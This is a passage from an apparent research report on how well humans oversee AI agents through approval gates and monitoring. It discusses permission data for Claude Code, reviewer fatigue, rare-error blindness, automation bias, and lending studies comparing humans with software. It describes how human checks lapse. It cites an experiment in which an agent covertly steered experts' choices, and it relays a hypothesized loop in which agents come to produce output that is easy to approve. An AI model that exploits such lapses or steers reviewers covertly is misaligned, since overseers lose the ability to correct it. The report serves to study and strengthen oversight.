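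The rise from 93% to 97% could also have happened without people becoming less careful. Better agents propose fewer bad actions, and the users may have changed between March and August. The lender's managers would learn almost nothing about the quality of review from a 99% approval rate at the offer gate. To measure the catch rate, they would need to plant offers with known errors, as Anthropic did with commands, or have someone re-examine a sample of approved offers.

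When the agent presents a whole plan before starting work, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap shows that they are willing to push back, but it doesn't reliably measure how carefully they review. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, so rejecting the plan may only mean "do the third step differently". A single command gives them much less to disagree with. The nearest equivalent to a plan at the lender would be a proposed change in pricing policy, where a reviewer can object to the reasoning as well as the result.

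### Many users stop reviewing individual actions

The approval rate also leaves out every action that didn't prompt the user. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a common language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

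People may grant a standing permission after careful thought or just to stop the interruptions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A company makes a similar choice when it marks a supplier as trusted and pays its invoices automatically. If an agent can later edit that supplier's bank details, the permission covers payments that nobody meant to allow.

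An earlier study gives a more favorable account of people who stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions with its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, or, in this report's terms, from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

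The data are consistent with that account but don't establish it. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or more active, from the beginning. Experienced users probably also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks need more correction. Users interrupt mainly for reasons other than safety: the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. An interruption rate is therefore no better than an approval rate as a measure of the share of dangerous actions users catch.

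Anthropic is cautious about extending the result beyond software, because the effort of checking an agent's output in fields such as finance could slow the growth of trust. Only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled on its general-purpose service appeared irreversible, so monitoring suits the sampled actions far better than it suits instant transfers.

### Fewer harmful sessions, but among flagged sessions only

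Anthropic also looked for signs that auto mode reduces actual harm. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

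These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. If users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones, the reported percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones. Auto mode would then look safer among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. These flagging numbers are invented, and the real ones could just as easily favor auto mode.

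Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so anyone who follows this advice brings riskier work into the manual group. The comparison shows that serious harm can follow manual approval, but not how much harm auto mode would have prevented. A bank would face the same problem if it sent its most suspicious payments to people and then compared losses on human-approved and automatic payments.

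### Careful reviewers don't look carefully at everything

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a survey of 203 developers. The survey covered seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files, connecting to outside services and running destructive commands. 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review.

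The survey also compared how developers review an agent's finished code with how they review the actions it takes along the way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference that chance could easily explain. But developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without close review.

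Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some action type, against 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds were still 2.8 times as high. People who pay attention to the risks may also be more honest about their own habits, so the result doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives a bank little reason to expect much from training that only describes past failures.

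Wu and colleagues' findings also complicate Anthropic's account of experienced users. Developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't report using more safeguards to compensate. However, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, while only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

These findings are self-reported, and the respondents weren't a representative sample. People may underestimate how often they skip a check, or admit it more freely in an anonymous survey than to an employer. Most respondents had also used Claude Code, so the survey is independent of Anthropic's research but not of its product. Lending has a similar split between output and actions. An underwriter might read the credit memo line by line but approve the record merge behind it at a glance.

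A credit memo is also harder to judge than a dangerous command because it often has no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomized trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis worked with an agent that secretly leaned toward one of two defensible options, chosen by a coin flip. On the analytical decisions, the specialists went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Neither option was wrong, so the specialists didn't miss an error by following the agent. But if an underwriter's agreement depends that heavily on the memo's lean, her signature adds little independent judgment about whether the electrician should get his loan.

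## Why do reviewers stop looking closely?

People usually blame "fatigue" when a reviewer approves something she should have stopped, but the word covers at least five different problems. A reviewer can lose concentration over a long shift, miss errors because they are rare, stop noticing a prompt she has seen many times, trust the agent too much, or choose badly because she has already made too many decisions. The cause matters because the remedies differ; a break may restore her concentration, for example, but it won't make the agent's memo less persuasive.

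### Attention drifts during a long watch

Psychologists call the loss of attention over time the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on it because wartime radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a plain clock face for two hours. The hand moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The watchers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. The decline largely disappeared when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, which supports short shifts and rotation.

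The result fits a human on the loop better than a reviewer at an approval gate. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts a double jump, which is over in a second, with a mammogram, which stays in front of the radiologist until she moves on. An offer at an approval gate also stays on the screen. The invented lender's supervisor, who is on the loop, watches a dashboard for a blip that may never come, which is closer to watching Mackworth's clock.

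Attention still matters when reviewers set their own pace. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If that holds for loan files, the effects of boredom and rarity are hard to separate, because long runs of sound offers make the job boring.

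### Rare errors are easy to miss, even for a fresh reviewer

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed about 30%, a four-fold increase that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also cites. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare. The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms, which shows they had become more inclined to answer "nothing there".

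Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Use-inspired basic research* recounts a study in which researchers gave radiologists 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also slipped the same cases into the hospital's normal workflow over many months. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers when half the cases showed cancer and 30% in normal work, where cancer is rare, according to the trade summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

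A reviewer can miss this much while behaving quite sensibly. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, someone who wants to minimize the total cost of mistakes blocks an action only when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence on the screen would be if the offer were harmful than if it were sound, and d is again the share of actions that are harmful. If half the offers are harmful and both mistakes cost the same, any ratio above 1 is enough. If 1% are harmful, the ratio must exceed 99. The table follows one hypothetical reviewer whose ability to tell harmful offers from sound ones never changes:

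| Share of offers that are harmful | Cost of a miss, compared with a false rejection | Catch rate | Sound offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 times as high | 58% | 4% |
| 1% | 100 times as high | 84% | 16% |

These figures assume that the evidence is normally distributed for both sound and harmful offers, with means two standard deviations apart. Alert reviewers who gave equal weight to both mistakes would catch a tenth of the harmful offers. To get back to 84%, they would have to treat a miss as 100 times worse than a false rejection, and they would then reject about 76 sound offers among the 480 they review each day. Reviewers are usually under pressure to approve instead, because a customer who is denied a loan complains the same week, while a loan based on the wrong income may take a year to go bad.

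Reviewers' expectations also depend on the feedback they get. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several tasks in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, but only if they were told whether their answers were right. One task was matching unfamiliar faces, which is similar to a bank's identity check. A long run of confirmed "nothing wrong" answers probably teaches people to expect nothing wrong. If so, a manager who tells reviewers that 99% of their approvals turned out fine may be making them worse at catching problems.

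How often each type of error occurs may matter more than how often harmful offers occur overall. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers at the lender might become good at spotting a mistyped interest rate and still pass the electrician's merged record because they have never seen one like it.

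The implied remedy is to plant some errors so that they seem less rare. Most alternatives have done poorly in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations, including slowing searchers down and pairing them up. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed known targets into a letter search. Detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment, with no significant increase in false alarms.

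Becker and colleagues' method has two drawbacks for a lender. Planted targets made up a quarter of all trials, which would mean planting them in 120 of the lender's 480 daily reviews. In another of their experiments, people got no better at finding a kind of target that was never planted. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases did no better than having two people screen each case. All this work concerns looking at images or letters, so applying it to credit memos is an extrapolation, though the arithmetic of rare events applies to any yes-or-no judgment.

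### A repeated warning stops registering

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. It is specific to a particular prompt and carries over from one day to the next, so even a rested reviewer can overlook that prompt. In a laboratory study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

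People still heed some warnings in everyday browsing. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013) reports data on more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, and Firefox users clicked through 33%. Yet Chrome users clicked through no more than about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Certificate warnings often came from harmless sites with a configuration mistake, so users had often ignored them safely. Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions by default, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. This may partly explain their lower rate, but the two browsers' warnings differed in other ways too. The data are consistent with habituation but don't separate its effect from other causes.

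Hospitals and clinics have the same problem with pop-up alerts about drugs and overdue tests. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared two explanations. Clinicians might be overloaded with work and uninformative alerts, or they might become desensitized to an alert they had seen for months. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and about 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. At that rate, a rise in repeats from 20% to 40% would cut acceptance by about a third.

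Workload itself had no detectable effect on acceptance, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. The second result counts against the simplest version of habituation, in which exposure alone makes people less responsive. It suggests that clinicians were reacting to how little information the repeated alerts contained. The study was observational, and acceptance doesn't measure how often clinicians caught real problems, since a doctor is right to override a useless reminder.

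Suppose the invented lender's software flags every file where bank deposits don't match stated income. Most self-employed applicants would trigger the flag for innocent reasons, so reviewers would learn to dismiss it. On the electrician's file, though, the flag might be the only visible sign of the stranger's salary. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that before changing reviewers' hours, the lender should stop showing them flags a colleague has already resolved and retire flags that almost never change a decision. Varying the look of the screen might also help, but it wouldn't fix a flag that is usually wrong.

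### A reliable agent invites less checking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviews decades of research on people who trust machines too much. It covers complacency, in which people fail to monitor a system because it usually works, and automation bias, in which they follow its advice even when evidence in front of them contradicts it. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

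In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers operate a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers had little reason to check the gauges themselves, and they caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths.

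In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés with help from AI of differing quality. Recruiters whose AI was right about 85% of the time judged applicants less accurately than those whose AI was right about 75% of the time. The recruiters with the better AI also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to take the AI's pick, which could explain the result. In a hypothetical case, recruiters who always follow the better AI would be right 85% of the time, while recruiters who correct half of the weaker AI's mistakes would reach 87.5%. Recruiting resembles lending more than flying a simulator does, because the applicant's file contains evidence the reviewer could weigh for herself.

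In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026), 34% named automation bias as the human factor that posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Another 27% named misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap, and 17% employees' unapproved use of AI. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer had expected incentives or skills to come first. The survey measures bankers' concerns, not how often their reviewers miss errors. Its categories also overlap because, as Duffus pointed out, people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

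Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, said AI output had become so good that "it feels like the AI understands things better than we do", and he could see how verification might slip. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business treated the opposite problem, time-consuming verification, as equally important. If an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them, the bank has saved nothing, and it has a commercial reason not to report the 11 hours. American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI* quotes a fintech executive who sometimes hears other executives justify a decision with "the LLM said I should do this".

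Hall also told American Banker that "our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error". This combines two problems, rarity and over-reliance, and both get worse as agents improve. Planting errors addresses rarity, but the natural remedy for over-reliance is to make the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's. An underwriter would estimate the electrician's income from his tax return, then open the memo. If her figure is far below the agent's, she has a reason to look for the second salary. This takes time, so the lender may be able to do it only for some files. Users may also dislike the extra step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites early evidence that people prefer systems without such obstacles.

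### Do many decisions lead to worse ones?

Decision fatigue means that making choices wears people out and makes their later choices worse, usually by pushing them toward the option that takes the least thought. The best-known example is a 2011 study of Israeli judges, who granted parole more often early in the day or after a food break. Critics have since argued that the study overstated the effect, partly because of how the cases were ordered.

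The best evidence from a bank comes from *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021), which analyzed requests from business borrowers to change the terms of loans they were struggling to repay. In March 2016, software decided the 64,950 simplest requests. Baer and Schnall studied 26,501 of the rest, which 30 full-time credit officers handled. The officers averaged 46 decisions a day and rejected about 60% of the requests, so Baer and Schnall treated rejection as the default.

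For a typical request, the modeled chance of approval was 36% before 11 a.m. It was about three percentage points lower from 11 to noon and four points lower from noon to 2 p.m. It recovered by mid-afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. Baer and Schnall estimated that if officers had decided every case as they did in the early morning, they would have approved another 569 requests. About 32 more loans would have been repaid, and the bank would have collected an extra $509,023 that month, more than nine times one officer's average monthly salary.

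The time-of-day pattern is better supported than the dollar figure. A workflow system controlled the order of cases, so officers couldn't save the easy ones for the morning. Time of day also only weakly predicted which loans borrowers later repaid, which suggests that the midday cases weren't riskier. Approvals took 1.7 minutes longer than rejections on average, but the midday dip remained after adjusting for that difference.

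The half-million-dollar estimate also depends on the assumption that approval itself made repayment more likely. Borrowers repaid 53% of the approved loans and 39% of the rejected ones, and the model adjusts for loan size, credit rating and similar facts. But an officer may have approved a request because of something in the file that the database didn't record, and the borrower may have repaid for the same reason. The estimate averages about $16,000 for each of 32 loans, while the median balance was $3,570, so a few large loans must account for much of the total.

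Baer and Schnall didn't know when the officers took breaks, so they had to use the time of day as a stand-in for tiredness. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues set out to avoid this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025). They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone line who rate how urgently callers need care. A journal accepted their hypotheses and analysis plan before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

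Their main comparison used calls from the early afternoon, when morning and afternoon shifts overlapped and callers reached nurses on either shift more or less at random. The morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and handled about four. If decision fatigue were real, the morning nurses should have given their usual rating more often, or chosen a higher one to be safe. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and just after breaks. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. These tests used far fewer calls (9,648 for the shift overlap and under 5,000 for the breaks) than the headline number, but enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers were looking for.

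Andersson and colleagues also found that the share of calls given the highest urgency rating rose from 14.8% around 8 a.m. to 19.3% around 6 p.m. They think the mix of callers probably changed during the day, for instance because clinics close, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue.

The two studies may differ because the bank's dip reflects something about midday other than tiredness, such as meetings, hunger or interruptions. Cases were assigned at random, so a change in the cases can't explain the dip, but a change in office conditions could. Another possibility is that the effect of tiredness is real but too small for the nurse study to detect. At its deepest, the bank's dip amounts to a 21% increase in the odds of rejection. Andersson and colleagues' 95% range for the change in the odds that a tired nurse would choose her usual rating ran from a 6% decrease to a 20%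 increase in the shift comparison, and from a 23% decrease to a 6% increase in the break comparison. A 21% increase falls just outside the first range and well outside the second, so small size alone is a poor explanation, though the two outcomes aren't strictly comparable.

Differences in the work itself may explain more. The credit officer saved a little time by rejecting a request and had no caller waiting. A nurse has a caller to answer and a decision-support system that takes her through the symptoms, and her usual rating isn't obviously less work than any other. Decision fatigue may therefore appear only where one answer is clearly easier and nothing in the procedure keeps the standard consistent. Many approval gates fit that description, because approval takes one click and rejection requires a written reason. If so, tired reviewers at the invented lender would err toward approval,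 although those at Baer and Schnall's bank erred toward rejection. A theory that can explain either direction after the fact is a weak guide, which is one of Andersson and colleagues' complaints about this field.

Other financial evidence has the same limits. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) includes a study of 386,924 forecasts by stock analysts, who became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. But they may start with the companies they know best, which could also explain the decline. On balance, decision fatigue is the least well supported of the five causes. Breaks cost little and are worth having for other reasons, but a lender shouldn't expect them to fix a low catch rate. It could test for fatigue by staggering shifts so that fresh and tired reviewers draw from the same queue at the same hour.

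### Reviewing may wear away the skill it needs

All five causes explain why reviewers miss errors they know how to find. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on agents gradually lose that knowledge. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". Automation leaves people the rare, difficult cases but takes over the routine work that maintained the skills they need for those cases.

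They argue that as agents do more of the work, people get less practice at finding and weighing evidence. As reviewers' skills and sense of what is going on fade, they begin to judge output by its surface, such as fluent prose or a tidy plan, and approve more of it. If developers then treat those approvals as a sign of quality and train on them, the argument continues, they will produce agents whose work is easy to approve, with confident summaries and simplified plans, and reviewers will scrutinize it even less.

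The evidence is strongest for the middle of this chain. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Other studies they cite found that users prefer AI models that agree with them too readily. As evidence of skill loss, they cite reports of deskilling and weaker critical thinking among people who use automation heavily. They also cite, as initial evidence, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI differs from checking an AI's loan memo, which requires the checker to at least read the memo. Their stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", therefore goes beyond what these studies measured.

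The last step, in which training on careless approvals produces agents that prompt more of them, is a hypothesis. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call it a "potential" feedback loop and don't report that anyone has observed it from start to finish. They also give no measurements of skill loss among people who approve agents' work in lending or payments. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while a long plan is still unfolding. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how fast reviewers' skills fade or whether experience with agents builds new ones.

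Even a slow loss of skill would matter for the invented lender. The three-minute reviews assumed earlier find 87.5% of the findable errors. If the reviewers' skill, κ in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, fell by half, the same three minutes would find about 65%. The team would still complete 480 reviews a day, so its approval bandwidth would appear unchanged.

The obvious remedy is practice, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If each of the lender's reviewers spent half a day a week working out applicants' incomes from the original documents, the team's capacity would fall by 10%, to an average of 432 offers a day. New hires who have only ever read agents' memos would need more than that, because they have no earlier skill to maintain. They would have to process some loans from scratch before they could usefully review any.

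## Do human-approved loans and offers turn out better than automated ones?

Reviewers who miss many errors can still improve a lender's results if the mistakes they fix cost more than the ones they introduce. To find out whether they do, researchers have to track what borrowers repay. They can compare full automation with an underwriter who decides alone from the applicant's file, or with one who receives a model's recommendation and then accepts, changes or rejects it, as at an approval gate.

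Suppose an underwriter alone gets 80 of 100 applications right and a model gets 90. The lender knows that the model is more accurate than the underwriter, but not whether she would improve on its recommendations. If she fixed six of its 10 mistakes and overturned two of its 90 correct answers, together they would get 94 right. If she fixed two and overturned six, they would get 86 right, and the lender would do better using the model alone.

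### Software against underwriters

The largest experiment involved car loans. In 2013, one of the ten biggest US car lenders launched a system that could underwrite loans without a person. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the system or a human underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analyzed the results in *Rise of the Machines*. About two million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

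The lender earned a profit of 26.4% on the loans that people underwrote and 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more on the software's loans. The default rate on the software's loans was 1.6 points (6.8%) lower, which implies that almost a quarter of the human-underwritten loans defaulted. Part of the extra profit came from interest rates, which were about 0.44 points higher on the software's loans. But higher rates usually make default more likely, so the lower default rate suggests that the software also matched loans to borrowers better.

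The published version of *Rise of the Machines* found that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the software's results stayed fairly level. In an earlier presentation of the data, Jansen and colleagues (2021) put the software's profit advantage at 4.1 points for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and about 1.9 points for the quarter with the highest.

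People lagged most on the complex cases in this experiment, which complicates the common plan of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to people. But Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by how far off a forecast of default was likely to be, given the data in the file. A person may struggle to weigh a low credit score against a high debt load and still be the only one who can find out why the borrower's income dropped last spring.

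The underwriters also had a reason to make bad loans. They bid against other lenders for each dealer's business and earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment tied to how their loans performed, according to Indarte's 2021 discussion of *Rise of the Machines*. The lender required a special exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who kept the loan just under that limit could offer a more attractive rate and was more likely to win the contract.

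Human-underwritten loans bunched just below 125%, and these loans went to riskier borrowers at lower interest rates. After three years, the default rate in this band was eight percentage points (38%) lower for the software's loans than for human-underwritten ones. The software's profit advantage in the band was 7.5 points, nearly three times its overall advantage.

So at least part of the human shortfall came from how the lender paid people, which it could have changed without replacing them. Indarte points out that complex loans may be easier to manipulate. If so, the widening gap on those loans would be further evidence of bad incentives rather than of limited ability. Worse bunching among complex loans would support this explanation.

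Indarte also wanted data on rejected applicants, to confirm that the two groups started out alike. Profit margin also leaves out how many loans each side won. If people won more contracts by charging less, the gap in total profit would be smaller than the gap in margin. Car loans are also unusual because borrowers try hard to keep the car, so higher rates may cause fewer extra defaults on car loans than on other loans. As Indarte puts it, "You can sleep in your car, but you can't drive your house to work".

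The experiment tested a scoring algorithm, not a language-model agent. Its results support letting a well-tested model price and approve standard loans, but they don't show whether an agent can extract the right income from the electrician's tax return. A bad merge upstream would have given wrong data to both the software and the underwriters.

### What a loan officer can learn that the model can't

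Some facts about a borrower are hard to record as numbers, such as whether a shop's customers are loyal or whether the borrower's son would cover a missed payment. Lenders call these facts soft information. Indarte suspected that algorithms would do worse where soft information matters more, as in small-business lending.

One small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, has tried all three arrangements. Loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, when the company brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the software could no longer offset a borrower's risk by charging more interest. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a broader set of borrowers, for whom soft information probably mattered more.

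Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied the new arrangement in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026). The software uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

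Chen and colleagues analyzed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The officers set credit limits an average of 27% higher than the software recommended and cut the average interest rate from 18.15% to 14.51%. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan under the software's terms. Most of the difference in profit came from changes in the loan amount. The officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

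Chen and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished the good changes from the bad ones. The table shows their estimates, converted to dollars per $10,000 borrowed. Each figure is the difference in the officer's contribution between loans with the feature and loans without it.

| Feature of the loan or the decision | Difference per $10,000 borrowed |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | +$46 |
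| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +$44 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +$22 |
| Notes discuss the business's prospects | +$22 |
| Officer decided during peak hours | −$23 |
| Officer decided around a public holiday | −$38 |
| Officer asked for documents the software had already processed | −$48 |
| The employee handling the application was in a remote area | −$60 |
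| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | −$70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −$100 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | −$147 |

Soft information helped, but the benefits were smaller than the losses from favoritism and pressure to approve. Economists call these agency problems because the employee's interests differ from the employer's. The company itself had encouraged the pressure by installing a large screen that showed each officer's progress in real time.

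The rows about requested documents and loans elsewhere are meant to measure distrust of the algorithm. Chen and colleagues reason that the software handles such information better, so an officer who rechecks it or departs from the software's advice is probably overrating his own judgment. One officer did tell them that "we have better judgement than the model". But an officer might also ask for a business license because something in the meeting sounded wrong. The fatigue measures are also indirect because, like those in the study of bank credit officers described earlier, they rely on when people made decisions rather than how tired they were.

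In July 2024, the company changed its pay rule to judge officers equally on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted. Afterward, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and shared origins and remote locations did less damage. But falling behind in approvals and distrusting the algorithm did more damage, and fatigue effects were detectable only after the change. Being accountable for defaults may have made officers work harder at each decision and also trust the software less. The company separated its approval and sales departments around the same time, so the new pay rule may not explain all of these changes.

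The estimates have a serious weakness. Nobody knows what the loans would have earned on the software's terms, and Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been just as likely to default. Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the most troubling assumption. Suppose an officer doubles a loan and the borrower defaults because of the extra debt. The calculation also counts a default on the software's smaller loan, so it understates the loss the officer caused.

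Liu also notes that the data include only approved loans. If officers approved doubtful cases only after hearing something encouraging, their notes would partly reflect which cases they chose. When Chen and colleagues looked only at loans that didn't default, most of the results held. When they assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under either credit limit, only two of the five measures of soft information remained significant.

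The lender also recovers almost all the principal on bad loans, partly by contacting the borrower's relatives and business associates. A lender that recovers less would lose more from an officer's generosity. Even so, the finding that officers both help and hurt, depending on what they know and what they are paid for, is more believable than the 9% figure.

### More discretion helped with the least visible borrowers

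A randomized experiment avoids the invented comparison, though it answers a narrower question. Suppliers often let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which makes the suppliers lenders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment run with Credit2B, whose neural network recommends how much credit a supplier should give each customer.

In November 2018, a random half of 428 suppliers received a slider that let them move the recommended limit up or down. They were told to use it to apply their expertise and private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation but could still depart from it, although some needed a senior manager's approval. The experiment therefore compared people with more and less discretion, and neither group was fully automated.

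Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model but didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit toward customers with lower scores. Their customers' payment records and credit scores nevertheless improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, likewise describes larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders after suppliers departed from the model.

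The extra discretion detectably improved credit risk only for private companies with no presence on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Costello and colleagues suggest that models already used information that once only a person would have had. If so, knowing a customer becomes less of an advantage as more information about the customer is recorded as data. An agent that can read websites and interview transcripts might reduce that advantage further, but this experiment is too old to show whether it does.

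Human discretion made credit risk worse when suppliers were competing for the same customer, but it also brought in more orders. That could be a sensible trade, because the model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time, while the supplier also cared about sales. A reviewer can know more than the model about both the borrower and what the firm wants.

The data cover only five months, so they can't show whether the extra discretion improved results in the long run. Costello also sat on the company's advisory board.

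### Disagreeing at the right time

Extra information helps a reviewer only if she uses it to change the right decisions. The more accurate the model, the more selective she has to be, because there are fewer errors to catch. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a reviewer who caught its errors at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers would do more harm than good if she overturned more than about one in 700 sound recommendations.

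In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied this selectivity in a field experiment with loan applications. Evaluators first decided on their own, then received an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the reasons for the recommendation. The final decisions were better than both the evaluators' first decisions and the algorithm's. The experiment is directly relevant to approval gates because it compares a person reviewing a recommendation with the algorithm alone.

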